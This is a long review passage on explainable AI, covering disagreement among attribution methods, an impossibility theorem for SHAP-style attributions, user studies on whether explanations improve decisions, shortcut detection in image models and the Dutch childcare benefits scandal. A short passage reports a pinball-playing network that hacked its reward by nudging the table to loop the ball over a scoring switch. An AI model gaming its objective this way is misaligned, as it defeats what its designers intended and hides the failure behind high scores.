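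Two conflicting explanations can both be accurate. Suppose a lender's score is 3 points for each year in the current job plus 1 point for each 100 euros of monthly income. An applicant has been in her job for one year and earns 1,000 euros a month. With income measured in hundreds of euros, the gradients are 3 for years and 1 for income, so the job ranks first. Multiplying each gradient by the input gives 3 for years and 10 for income, so income ranks first. Both rankings describe the formula accurately, because the first is based on how fast the score changes with each feature and the second on how many points each feature contributed.

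Krishna and colleagues found the same split in their results on tabular data. Gradients and SmoothGrad consistently agreed, as did integrated gradients and gradient times input, but methods from different pairs disagreed strongly. Agreement is also weak evidence that explanations are correct, because similar methods can be wrong in the same way. LIME and Kernel SHAP, for example, could easily be, since both hide the same patches of a photograph and fit a linear model to the results.

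Explanation methods disagreed at least as much on neural networks as on logistic regression. Krishna and colleagues suggest that complex models are harder to approximate, so the methods go wrong in different ways. This is plausible, but the comparison can't confirm it because it doesn't include a known correct explanation.

### What the impossibility theorem rules out

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, avoid that difficulty by asking what a person could learn from perfectly calculated attributions. They consider someone who wants to know how the model behaves near one case, for example whether a slightly higher income would raise or lower an applicant's score. If she has only the attributions, and the method has two common properties, she can't be sure of doing better than guessing.

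The two properties are completeness, meaning that the attributions add up to the difference between the output and the baseline, and linearity. A method is linear, in their sense, if it treats each feature separately whenever the model just adds up a separate curve for each one. SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties. In a model of that additive kind, the attribution for feature j must therefore be

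φⱼ = fⱼ(xⱼ) − E[fⱼ(Xⱼ)],

which is the height of the feature's curve at her value minus its average height over the baseline. What she wants to know is the slope of the curve, and the formula doesn't contain it.

Suppose two lenders score applicants on income alone. At both, an applicant who earns 1,500 euros a month scores 25, and the baseline is someone who earns 3,000 euros and scores 50. Between those incomes, lender A's score rises steadily, while lender B's falls to 20 at 1,700 euros and then climbs to 50. The explanation attributes −25 to income at both lenders, but a raise of 200 euros a month would take the applicant to about 28 at lender A and 20 at lender B.

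The theorem states that for any rule that uses only the attributions to decide between two kinds of behaviour,

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity.

Sensitivity is the chance that the rule detects the behaviour when it is present, and specificity is the chance that it correctly reports its absence. Both refer to the worst case among all the models the developers might have trained. Guessing by coin flip gives one half on each, which already reaches the limit.

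The theorem requires the baseline to include values outside the neighbourhood in question, and a single training case with a very different income is enough. It also requires a family of possible models rich enough to combine any behaviour near the case being explained with straight-line pieces further away. Moderately sized neural networks meet this second condition, but linear models don't, and most attribution methods describe linear models correctly.

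The theorem concerns the worst case, so it doesn't establish how often attributions mislead people about models that developers actually train. It also doesn't cover LIME, which is not complete. It doesn't show that methods must disagree, although Sarpong and Commey infer this from it, because two methods could both give −25 and both be uninformative about the effect of a raise. The attribution itself is still correct, since income does account for the whole 25-point gap at both lenders.

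However, the failures can be common. Bilodeau and colleagues analyse models of the form f(x) = axⁿ − x, with a drawn from a bell curve around zero. If n = 2, x = 1, and the baseline values average 0 while their squares average 0.6, the attribution is 0.4a − 1 and the slope is 2a − 1. These have opposite signs when a is between 0.5 and 2.5, which happens about 30 per cent of the time.

They also ran experiments on five tabular datasets, including one on credit approval, and three image datasets. For each dataset, they trained ten networks, picked 20 cases and checked whether the attributions showed if raising a feature would increase the output. SHAP and integrated gradients performed about as well as guessing in almost every test. On the tabular data, plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better. On images, no method clearly beat guessing, but they tested single pixels,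 and people usually look at whole regions of a heat map.

People use Shapley values to predict the effect of a change, though defenders can fairly object that they were never meant for this. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials that took Shapley values close to zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on the trial's survival measure, which is not a valid inference in general.

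They recommend choosing a specific question and answering it by running the model on altered cases. With ten features and a model whose output changes smoothly, about 20,000 runs would show, over 90 per cent of the time, whether a 5 per cent change in the features can move the output by more than 1 per cent. A lender needs only one run to find out whether 500 euros more would get a particular applicant approved. Counterfactual explanations rely on such runs, so the theorem doesn't affect them. Anyone who has only attributions must also trust the developer, who can design a model so that its attributions look harmless.

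### A simulation with correlated features

In June 2026, two Bank of England employees, Cickovic and Serafino, published a simulation that appears even more damaging in *Explainability in machine learning*, a post on the Bank's staff blog. They generated datasets with 50,000 rows and 50 features. The features were independent in one version and mildly correlated in the other, with a median correlation of about 0.20, which they describe as typical of credit and economic data. The outcome was always a weighted sum of the features plus noise. They fitted a linear regression, a random forest, a boosted model and a neural network, explained each with SHAP, LIME, partial dependence and permutation importance, and repeated this 500 times.

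When the features were independent, all four methods ranked them almost exactly by their true weights. When the features were correlated, the median rank agreement typically fell to between 0.3 and 0.8, and some runs had negative agreement. In many runs, one of the three most important features dropped far down the ranking or out of the top ten. Cickovic and Serafino conclude that when features are correlated, the methods are unreliable for identifying which ones drive a model's behaviour.

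The simulation doesn't test that conclusion because, like Katakam's comparison, it scores the explanations against the process that generated the data, not against the fitted models. For example, loan amount and monthly repayment usually rise together. If defaults depend on the loan amount but a model has learned to rely on the repayment, a faithful explanation will rank the repayment first, and the simulation would count that as an error.

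Comparing the rankings with the linear regression's fitted weights would have been a better check, and an easy one. When a model adds up weighted features measured on the same scale, permutation importance, partial dependence and the usual form of SHAP all rank the features by the size of their fitted weights, apart from sampling error. If one of these rankings differs substantially from the true one, the explanation is accurately describing a model whose fitted weights differ from the true weights. Cickovic and Serafino don't report how the rankings compared with the fitted weights, so it is unclear how much of the fall came from the explanations.

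### True to the model or true to the data

SHAP has two forms, which differ in whether they report what the model does. Suppose a lender records each applicant's income twice, from a payslip and from the tax office, and the two figures always match. The model uses only the payslip figure. The average score is 50, and one applicant scores 25. Interventional SHAP fills in unknown features by averaging over all applicants, while conditional SHAP averages only over applicants who share the known values.

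| | Interventional | Conditional |
|---|---|---|
| Expected score, nothing known | 50 | 50 |
| Expected score, payslip income known | 25 | 25 |
| Expected score, tax-office income known | 50 | 25 |
| Expected score, both known | 25 | 25 |
| Attribution to payslip income | −25 | −12.5 |
| Attribution to tax-office income | 0 | −12.5 |

The interventional form gives all the credit to the figure the model uses, while the conditional form splits it equally between the two figures, because knowing the tax-office figure is enough to predict the score. *Asymmetric Shapley values* (2019) describes Shapley's rules as giving no credit to a feature that is disconnected from the output, and equal credit to features that are identically informative about it. The tax-office figure is disconnected from the output but as informative about it as the figure the model uses, so its credit depends on which of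 these facts the expected scores reflect.

*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) argues that neither form is right in general and that the choice should depend on the application. A lender that has to give its actual reasons, or a developer looking for a bug, needs the interventional form. A researcher who wants to know which facts about people carry information about repayment can use the conditional form, but *The many Shapley values for model explanation* (2019) finds it highly sensitive to sparse data. Suppose the applicant in the earlier example is the only person in the data with exactly her income, and the only one with exactly her debt. The average over people who share either value is then her own score, so each feature gets −12.5, however differently the model treats them.

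Reporting the two incomes as one group avoids the conflict, because the group gets −25 under both forms. Cickovic and Serafino recommend grouping related features. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that attributions to single features can fail even for very simple functions with one group of correlated features, while attributions to groups can succeed. But a group score hides which record the model used, and an applicant whose payslip figure is wrong would need to know that.

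The Bank simulation is still a useful warning to the many people who treat attributions as facts about the world. In *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation*, Ragodos, Wang and colleagues (2024) examined 150 business research papers that used SHAP or LIME and found that 42 per cent used the explanations to draw conclusions about the data. In their simulations, the explanations often gave the wrong direction for a feature's effect, even with independent features, a linear process and an accurate model. One reason is that SHAP combines a feature's effect with how far its value is from the average. If each extra year in a job adds 2 points to an applicant's score and she is 3 years below average, her attribution is −6, even though more years raise the score. This attribution is faithful to the model, but it would be a mistake to conclude from it that staying in a job lowers scores.

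### The defenders' reply

Sarpong and Commey's demand that researchers report their assumptions is also the basis of the best general defence of attribution methods. They trace many reported failures to five choices that often go unstated:

- what it means for a feature to be absent, as in the two forms of SHAP;
- the baseline for comparison;
- the path from the baseline to the case;
- which altered cases count as nearby, as in LIME;
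- for methods that pass the output back through a network layer by layer, which quantity must stay constant on the way.

Suppose a model outputs 1 if an applicant has both a job and a bank account, and 0 otherwise. Comparing an applicant who has both with someone who has neither gives the job and the account half the credit each for the output. Comparing her with someone who has only a job gives the account all the credit. Both answers are correct. Sarpong and Commey consider dependence on the baseline, here the person used for comparison, a fault only if researchers don't report which baseline they used, or present the result as the only correct one.

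They also propose a procedure for investigating disagreements. A researcher should first check that both methods explain the same output in terms of the same features, then that they use the same baseline and define a feature's absence in the same way, and finally how much each explanation would change with more computing time. Only a conflict that remains after these checks is a real disagreement between methods. Many of the pairs that Krishna and colleagues compared would fail an early check. Plain gradients and Kernel SHAP, for example, measure different quantities, so it would be strange if they always agreed.

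Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Robustness*, make a similar argument about stability tests, which add slight noise to an image and check whether the explanation changes. In one example, shifting each pixel at random by up to 0.05 made a network misclassify about half of the altered images. If the network treats the noisy image differently, a faithful explanation should change too. They propose comparing explanations only for images that the network treats alike.

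The reply is convincing about disagreement and baselines, but it doesn't work as a defense of guided backpropagation. A heat map that stays the same when the network's weights are random doesn't explain the network, whatever question is asked. The reply is also little help to a refused applicant. A letter that attributes 15 points to her income is incomplete unless it states the baseline and the form of SHAP, and few applicants could use that information. Even with every choice stated, the attribution wouldn't show her whether a raise would help.

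### Testing explanations on known models

Common tests of faithfulness also have problems. The simplest is to remove the features that an explanation ranks highest and measure how much the prediction changes. But a photograph with areas greyed out is unlike anything in the network's training data, so the prediction may change for that reason alone. Retraining the model without those features, as Katakam did, avoids this problem but can also mislead. In the example of the lender with two copies of income, a faithful explanation ranks the payslip figure first, but a model retrained without it can use the tax-office figure and lose no accuracy, so the explanation appears to have failed. Sarpong and Commey report that popular measures of faithfulness often rank explanation methods differently.

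Researchers would get better evidence from models whose behaviour they already know. They can plant a shortcut in the training data, such as a word that always accompanies one label, confirm by experiment that the model relies on it, and count how often each explanation method ranks it near the top. The husky and wolf experiment was an early version of this with a single model. Researchers can also test a method on a readable model by checking its explanations against the model's rules. However, a method may do well on planted flaws and simple rules but badly on the models organisations use.

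None of the studies above examined a model that a lender or hospital was using to make decisions. Researchers could test such a model by choosing a question in advance, such as whether a modest change in one feature would raise an applicant's score, and recording the answer an ordinary user would draw from the explanation. They could then check that answer by running the model on the altered case, and repeat this for thousands of applicants. If the answers were almost always right, the impossibility theorem would matter little for lending, and Rudin's objection would be much weaker there. If they were right only slightly more than half the time, lenders should stop using attributions to advise applicants and run the model on the altered application instead.

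## Do people decide better when shown explanations?

Even if a lender's explanations passed such a test, they might not improve its decisions, because a loan officer who sees an accurate account of why a model scored an applicant badly can still refuse the wrong person. The arguments for explaining opaque models and for using readable ones both rest partly on the hope that people will use what they see to decide when to follow a model and when to overrule it. Researchers have tested whether people do this by giving them the same or similar predictions and showing the reasons to only some of them.

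### What to compare

Many studies find that people decide better with a model's advice and explanations than alone. This doesn't show that the explanations help, because the advice alone could account for the improvement. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) lists several such studies in which the model did better by itself than people did with its help. In one of them, people trying to spot fake hotel reviews were right 51.1 per cent of the time alone and 74.6 per cent with help, but the model by itself was right 87.0 per cent of the time.

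The accuracy of a person who makes the final decision with a model's advice is

accuracy = a × r + (1 − a) × w,

where a is the share of cases the model gets right, r is how often the person decides correctly in those cases, and w is how often she decides correctly when the model is wrong. A low w can be a sign of over-reliance, which means following a system's output when it is wrong and one's own judgement would have been right. A good explanation would raise w without lowering r. An explanation that merely makes people agree more raises r and lowers w.

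Average accuracy can hide the harm when explanations make people worse at catching a model's errors. Suppose a loan model is right in 84 per cent of cases, and explanations raise r, staff accuracy when the model is right, from 95 to 97 per cent but lower w, staff accuracy when it is wrong, from 60 to 50 per cent. Overall accuracy goes from 89.4 to 89.5 per cent, so the explanations look harmless. If the economy changes and the model is right only 60 per cent of the time, the same explanations reduce overall accuracy from 81.0 to 78.2 per cent, because staff now have more errors to catch and are worse at catching them.

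### Explanations against confidence scores

Bansal and colleagues chose tasks on which people and the model were about equally accurate, so that each could correct the other's mistakes. They recruited 1,626 online workers to judge whether beer or book reviews were positive, or to answer logic questions from the American law school admission test. Each condition had about 100 participants. On the review tasks, workers earned an extra bonus if they got more than 90 per cent right. The model was right 84 per cent of the time, so they couldn't earn this bonus by copying it.

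On the beer reviews, people working alone got 82 per cent right. Those who saw the model's prediction and its confidence got 89 per cent, better than either the people or the model alone. Those who also saw the words that LIME ranked as most influential got 88 per cent. The one-point difference was not significant, and explanations brought no significant improvement on the other tasks either.

The averages hid the pattern seen in the loan example. On the beer reviews and the logic questions, explaining the model's answer made people more accurate when the model was right and less accurate when it was wrong. But on the book reviews, explanations improved accuracy by 5 per cent when the model was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that people found most of the model's mistakes there obvious and so learned to rely on it less.

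As a remedy, they also had the program highlight evidence for the second most likely answer as well as the first when the model's confidence was low. People then agreed with the model less often in these cases, but they still had to find the right answer themselves, and their accuracy did not rise significantly. Yet people liked the best version of these explanations, in which a researcher had chosen the highlighted phrases by hand. On the beer reviews, 70 per cent of those who saw it rated the model's help as useful, compared with 57 per cent of those who saw only the confidence score.

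### Why reasons persuade people of wrong answers

An explanation of a prediction usually lists reasons for it, and a wrong prediction can have reasons too. One book review in the experiment began with praise and ended with criticism. The model classified it as positive, and a reader who saw only the opening highlighted might well have stopped reading there. For the logic questions, a researcher wrote a short argument for every possible answer, so a wrong recommendation came with an argument in the same style as a right one.

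Faithful explanations don't prevent this. If the model relied on the opening sentence, highlighting that sentence is accurate but still misleads the reader about the review. To benefit, she has to recognise that the model's reason is a bad one, and someone who knows enough to do that might have noticed the mistake without help. Martens and colleagues define a good explanation as one that fits the recipient's mental model. This makes sense if the aim is understanding, but a loan officer may be least likely to question an explanation that matches what she already believes.

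Some studies can't detect whether explanations lead people to follow wrong advice because of how they were designed. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* (2024) reports a benefit, but the experiment included only cases in which the advice was correct, so anything that made people agree with the advice more often would have improved accuracy.

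### An apartment with three bathrooms

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested whether people notice a model's mistakes when they can see its whole rule. In four experiments, 3,800 online participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a model that added up weighted features. Some participants saw the weights and others saw only the predictions, and the model used either two features or eight. The predictions were the same across versions for nearly every apartment, so any difference in behaviour came from the display.

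In the first experiment, people who saw the weights of the two-feature model were the best at guessing what it would predict. But they followed it no more closely than people who saw an eight-feature black box, even though everyone would have done better, on average, by copying the model on ordinary apartments. The researchers then showed everyone an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom, so the two extra ones raised its estimate by $700,000. People who could see that weight corrected the estimate less than people who couldn't. A second experiment, with prices typical of the whole country, gave the same result.

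In the third experiment, participants estimated every price themselves before they saw the model, and seeing the weights was no longer a disadvantage. The disadvantage returned in the fourth experiment, except among people who were warned that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think that the numbers describing the model distracted people from the facts about the apartment. They recommend warning users about unusual cases, asking for their own estimate first, and hiding the model's details until users request them.

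These results count against the idea that readable models help users catch errors as they work. They are weaker evidence against Rudin's broader case, because the participants were lay people estimating a price, whereas the doctors who found the asthma rule were examining the model itself. A hospital can have experts examine a model before it goes into use without showing its weights to the staff who use it.

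### Clinicians and a biased model

In *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, Malcom and Smith describe an experiment by Sarah Jabbour and colleagues at the University of Michigan in which the explanations showed that the model relied on bad reasons. The participants were 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states. They had to decide whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease had caused a patient's breathing to fail. Without help, they got 73.0 per cent of the diagnoses right.

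Each clinician then saw three cases with predictions from an ordinary model and three with predictions from a deliberately biased one. The biased model might, for example, rate pneumonia as likely for anyone aged 80 or over. Half of the clinicians also saw heat maps of the chest X-rays. The biased model's heat maps highlighted irrelevant areas, such as low-density bones, which are common in old age. The table gives the change in accuracy from 73.0 per cent, in percentage points.

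| | Prediction only | Prediction and heat map |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The heat maps recovered about two points of the loss, which could easily be due to chance. The plausible range runs from a further loss of 2.7 points to a recovery of 7.2, so the experiment doesn't rule out a useful benefit. But even with the heat maps, clinicians did much worse with the biased model than with no model.

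In the husky and wolf experiment, similar heat maps led most of the students who had trusted a bad model to stop trusting it. But those students had taken a machine learning course, and the researchers asked them how the model worked. A clinician looking at a highlighted bone has to work out that the model may be judging age from bone density and using age as a proxy for a diagnosis, while also trying to diagnose the patient. Jabbour told Malcom and Smith that clinicians have to understand both the explanation and what it is communicating.

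Even with an ordinary model, heat maps may add little. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (2026) describes a study of 35 neurosurgeons who each read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5 to 87.7 per cent when they saw a model's predictions. It rose to 88.5 per cent when they also saw SmoothGrad heat maps, but this further gain was not significant. The review rated only eight of its studies (15.7 per cent) as having a low risk of bias.

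### Radiologists who read a model's reasoning

Written reasons have worked better in at least one experiment. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy in radiology*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) asked 101 American radiologists to diagnose 20 cases each. A control group of 24 worked without help. The others saw output from the language model GPT-4 in one of three forms: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five diagnoses with a short justification for each, or a diagnosis with a chain of thought (reasoning that a language model writes out step by step before it answers).

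The radiologists who saw the chain of thought scored 12.2 percentage points higher than the control group and 7.2 points higher than those who saw mainly the diagnosis. The second difference is the relevant one for judging explanations, but it is uncertain. Those two groups had 23 and 24 members, and the plausible range for the difference is 0.3 to 14.2 points.

The advice also differed in quality. GPT-4 was right in 80 per cent of cases when it wrote out its reasoning and in 75 per cent when it gave a plain diagnosis. Since radiologists followed correct advice about nine times in ten, this five-point difference could account for more than half of the 7.2 points. An analysis that controlled for the correctness of the advice still favoured the chain of thought. But when Spitzer and colleagues looked only at cases in which all the forms of advice were equally right or wrong, they found no significant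 effect.

The researchers think the reasoning helped radiologists notice the model's errors. This fits the comparison with the ranked list: when both the diagnosis and its explanation were wrong, radiologists followed the list's first choice 80.0 per cent of the time and the chain of thought only 30.4 per cent. But in such cases they followed a diagnosis given without reasoning about as often, 30.6 per cent of the time. GPT-4 alone did better than every group of radiologists.

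Spitzer and colleagues cite research which found that computer suggestions improve diagnoses most when doctors see them before forming their own hypotheses. This finding complicates the advice to let people judge first. Early advice probably has more influence whether it is right or wrong, so which order is better depends on how often the model is wrong.

### The average over 106 experiments

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combines 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It measures effects with Hedges' g, which is the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation of individual scores. If people's accuracy has a standard deviation of 10 points, a g of 0.5 means a difference of 5 points.

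On average, people with a model's help did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than the person or the model alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23). The combination beat both when people were better than the model (g = 0.46), but did worse than the model alone when the model was better (g = −0.54). One study that Vaccaro and colleagues cite found both patterns with the same design and equally accurate models.

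| Task | People alone | Model alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues found no significant difference between experiments that included explanations and those that didn't, and they suggest that researchers give explanations less attention. They suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the model.

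That recommendation goes somewhat beyond the evidence. The analysis compares results across experiments that also differed in their tasks, participants and models, so it could easily miss a modest effect of explanations. Vaccaro and colleagues acknowledge that explanations might help with only some kinds of model, and that they had too few studies to check. But if explanations reliably produced large improvements, some sign of it should have appeared in 106 experiments.

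### How rarely researchers check

Most papers that propose explanation methods do not test them on people. Moshkovitz and colleagues analysed 617 explainability papers from three leading machine learning conferences in 2023 and 2024. Of these, 77 per cent proposed new methods and 56 per cent claimed to test faithfulness, but only 11 per cent included user studies.

These figures are approximate because a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, classified the papers. The researchers checked 25 of its answers by hand and agreed with 22 (88 per cent). The error rate in that small sample is about as large as the share of papers with user studies, although whether a paper includes a user study should be one of the easier things to classify. The survey also left out conferences on human-computer interaction, where user studies are more common.

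Moshkovitz and colleagues also surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners who had used explanation methods. Fifteen said they did not know how to check an explanation's quality, and four had run a user study. Yet 26 said the methods had helped them significantly or moderately. The sample is too small for precise estimates, and people who found explanations useful may have been more willing to answer. The respondents may be right that the methods helped, but Bansal's participants also valued explanations that did not make them more accurate.

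### Debugging, auditing and contesting

The evidence that explanations help is stronger for debugging than for everyday decisions. Ribeiro's volunteers improved a text classifier by removing the irrelevant words that LIME had exposed. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues saw from the visible weights of their own model that it overvalued bathrooms, and they designed the three-bathroom apartment to exploit this flaw. Unlike a clinician, a debugger is looking for flaws, can examine many cases, and can test a suspicion by changing the data and rerunning the model.

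Brookings' *Explainability won't save AI* reports that organisations use explanations mainly for debugging. Frequent use doesn't prove that explanations help, however, and Bansal and colleagues cite research in which explanations led data scientists to trust models too much.

None of these experiments tested whether explanations help auditors find a hidden fault in a model, and only three practitioners (8.8 per cent) in the 2026 survey had used explanations for compliance. A useful experiment would give auditors a set of models, some with a planted bias, and compare auditors who had explanations with auditors who had only test results. It would have to count both the faults they found and their false alarms.

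Evidence is also missing on whether explanations help people contest decisions. The experiments on advice are a poor substitute because their participants choose whether to follow a model, while a refused loan applicant decides whether to challenge the refusal and may know that the lender has facts about her wrong. An explanation could help her find the error, or it could sound so reasonable that she gives up a good case. To find out which happens more often, a lender could randomly vary the detail in its refusal letters and compare how many mistaken refusals applicants get overturned.

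## Would an explanation have revealed the wrong goal?

An applicant who gets a mistaken loan refusal overturned corrects one decision, but the lender's model may have a fault that affects thousands of others. Advocates of explanations hope that people will find such faults by asking why the model produced a particular output, though how well this works depends on the kind of fault.

### Wrong inputs, wrong targets and changed surroundings

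A lender's model can use an input that it shouldn't, such as the applicant's sex. It can also have the wrong target, as when the lender wants to avoid loans that harm people but trains the model to predict only default. Even if the inputs and target are sound, the lender's use of the scores can affect later applications. Applicants it refuses may turn to expensive lenders, fall behind on payments, and reapply with worse credit records.

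Suppose the applicant who scored 25 receives a SHAP explanation. If the model used her sex, the explanation could attribute some of her 25 missing points to it. If the target was wrong, or if an earlier refusal had driven her into debt, the explanation would still attribute 15 points to income and 10 to debt, just as it would if nothing were wrong.

LIME, SHAP, integrated gradients and counterfactual searches work from the model, the case, and altered or comparison cases. Their formulas include neither the outcome the organisation wanted nor the data its decisions will produce. If one lender uses a function to predict default and another uses the same function to predict hardship, they will get identical explanations, although the function may suit only one of them.

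Readers can sometimes fill in what the formulas leave out, as doctors did with the asthma rule. But a short treatment history would have looked like a sensible reason for the health-cost algorithm's low score.

### Source tags on photographs of horses

Explanations have clearly succeeded in some cases at showing that a model relied on the wrong inputs. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) compared a neural network with an older type of image classifier on a standard collection of 9,963 photographs. Both were very accurate on test images. The researchers made heat maps with layer-wise relevance propagation, which works backward through the model to divide its output among the pixels, so that the pixels' scores add up to the output.

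For a photograph of a horse, the neural network's heat map highlighted the horse and its rider, while the older classifier's highlighted the lower left corner, where a tag named the photograph's source. About a fifth of the horse photographs had such a tag. When the researchers cut the tag out, the classifier's evidence for "horse" became much weaker, and when they pasted it onto a picture of a Ferrari, the classifier's answer changed from "car" to "horse". The test images had not exposed the flaw because they came from the same collection and carried the same tags.

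*Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019) points out that, in an extreme case like this, explaining a single test image can be enough. But the image has to contain the tag. A developer who inspects ten random horse photographs has an 89 per cent chance of seeing at least one tag (1 − 0.8¹⁰). If only one photograph in a hundred had a tag, the chance would be about 10 per cent.

Lapuschkin and colleagues therefore wrote a program that makes heat maps for every image in a category and sorts them into groups of similar maps, so that a person needs to examine only the groups. For the older classifier's horse images, it found four:

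- the horse and rider;
- a source tag on an upright photograph;
- a source tag on a wide photograph;
- hurdles and other riding equipment.

The program also found a flaw in the neural network. Software had padded the photographs to make them square, and the padding around aeroplanes was mostly plain blue, which the network used as evidence for "aeroplane". The researchers had missed this when they looked through heat maps for all 20 categories by hand.

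In another of their examples, heat maps helped to expose a faulty objective. A network that had learned to play a pinball video game got excellent scores, but its heat maps showed that it ignored the flippers. When the researchers watched those games, they saw the network nudging the table so that the ball rolled back and forth over a scoring switch indefinitely. A real pinball machine would have ended the turn after a few hard nudges. This is reward hacking, which means scoring well on an objective in a way its designers did not want. The researchers used the heat maps to find which games to watch, but they recognised the problem by watching the ball, and a lender cannot observe what happens to the people it refuses in the same way.

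### COVID-19 in chest X-rays

Early in the pandemic, several research groups reported that neural networks could detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, 2020) trained networks in the same way. The 408 positive images came from scientific publications and websites, and the 112,120 negative images from one American hospital. Any consistent difference between the two sources therefore predicted the disease perfectly in the training data.

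The networks did well on held-out images from these sources but lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from Spain. Heat maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also frequently highlighted laterality markers, the labels that show which side of the body is which. The style of these markers differed between the sources, which could explain the drop. When DeGrave and colleagues swapped the markers between a positive and a negative image, the predictions changed accordingly, and by significantly more than when they swapped random patches of the same size.

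The outside test showed that something was wrong before anyone looked at a heat map, so an advocate of testing could also cite this case as support. DeGrave and colleagues reply that an outside test can miss a shortcut that works everywhere. For example, the networks could recognise a patient's sex at new hospitals as well as old ones. If men made up 60 per cent of positive cases and 40 per cent of negative cases at an old hospital and a new one, a model that detected only sex would have an AUC of 0.60 at each, without detecting any disease.

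DeGrave and colleagues conclude that such models should be explained before anyone uses them on patients. Their case supports using explanations to raise suspicions, but swapping the markers gave stronger evidence, and a developer who already suspected the markers could have swapped them without first explaining the model. Researchers can also look for shortcuts without explaining the model they plan to use. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes networks that each detect one irrelevant property of an X-ray, such as its sharpness. If one of them can separate the positive from the negative cases, the dataset contains that shortcut. The method found sharpness and contrast shortcuts in a collection assembled by computer scientists, but not in three collections curated by medical professionals.

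### Flaws that nobody suspects

Someone who inspects a model before its release usually doesn't know what flaw to look for. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, studied this situation by planting one of three signals in training images: a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background. The models estimated bone age from hand X-rays, graded knee arthritis or identified dog breeds. The researchers counted a model as flawed if adding the signal to other images changed its answer to the category associated with that signal more than 85 per cent of the time.

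They scored each heat map by its similarity to the correct one, which would highlight only the planted signal. A score of 1 means the two are identical. On images that contained the signal, the average scores were 0.47 to 0.88 for the tag but only 0.13 to 0.35 for the blur. The heat maps also gave false alarms, since those of sound models, which ignored the tag, still scored 0.41 to 0.81 against a map that highlighted only the tag.

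Adebayo and colleagues then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, whether they would recommend a dog-breed model for use. They warned only some participants about possible spurious signals. The table gives the median answers on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely).

| Shown with the predictions | Flawed model, no warning | Flawed model, warning | Sound model, no warning | Sound model, warning |
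|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad heat map | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Concept scores | 3 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| No explanation | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 |

Without a warning, people who saw explanations were less willing to recommend the flawed model, but no group clearly rejected it. The influential training images lowered the rating of the sound model just as much, so they seem to have made people more doubtful of both models without helping them tell the two apart. The flawed model's median rating was below 3 only among people who had both a warning and concept scores. A concept score measures how strongly a prediction depends on something the user names and supplies examples of, such as stripes, so users have to suspect a flaw before they can use the score to confirm it.

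This result is less encouraging than the husky and wolf experiment, but the two are consistent if explanations mainly help people notice visible flaws they are ready to recognise, such as a reliance on snow.

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, object that similarity scores are hard to interpret, and propose a different test. For each planted signal, they trained 100 flawed and 100 sound models on images of simple shapes. They also trained a program to distinguish the flawed models from the sound ones using only the explanations. On new models, it was right 72 to 83 per cent of the time with heat maps and 80 to 89 per cent with influential training images, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Cardozo and colleagues conclude that explanations often contain information about a flaw that people can't see.

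The conclusion is plausible, but the program had an advantage over any real auditor. It had learned from 70 flawed and 70 sound models, all correctly labelled, and the flawed ones all relied on the same signal as the models in the test. An auditor could usefully do the same for a list of common flaws, but not for a flaw that nobody had thought to list.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Netherlands pays part of parents' childcare costs, up to 96 per cent for those on low incomes. It pays in advance, works out the final amount later and reclaims any excess. In 2013 the tax authority adopted a risk model to select applications for checking. According to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), which draws on official inquiries, the model's developers compared correct past applications with incorrect ones. The model gave each new application points for several dozen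 risk factors, added up the points, and adjusted itself over time. One factor was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. NL Times, an English-language news site, reports that from at least March 2016 the model also gave higher risk scores to people on low incomes.

The tax authority approved low-risk applications automatically and sent those with the highest risk scores to an official, without telling the official why they had scored highly. Payments stopped as soon as the model selected a family. Parents who asked what they had done wrong often got no answer.

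An explanation could easily have exposed a wrong input in this case. Because the score was a sum of points, the authority could have printed exactly how many points each factor added, and a parent or a court could have seen that some came from not being Dutch. Officials might not have objected, however. After a fraud alert involving 120 to 150 Ghanaian nationals, the authority investigated all 6,047 applicants with that nationality. Staff who thought this reasonable might have accepted foreign citizenship as a good reason for suspicion. The government later told Amnesty that considering citizenship did not mean using nationality as a risk factor, an argument Amnesty rejects.

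The list of points would not have revealed what the authority did when it found a mistake. If parents had left out a signature or paid their own share of the costs late, the authority could reclaim everything they had received and stop future payments. Poorer families had received more, so they often owed more. If officials had labelled a parent a fraudster and the debt was over 3,000 euros, the authority assumed intent or gross negligence without checking, and refused to let the parent repay in instalments.

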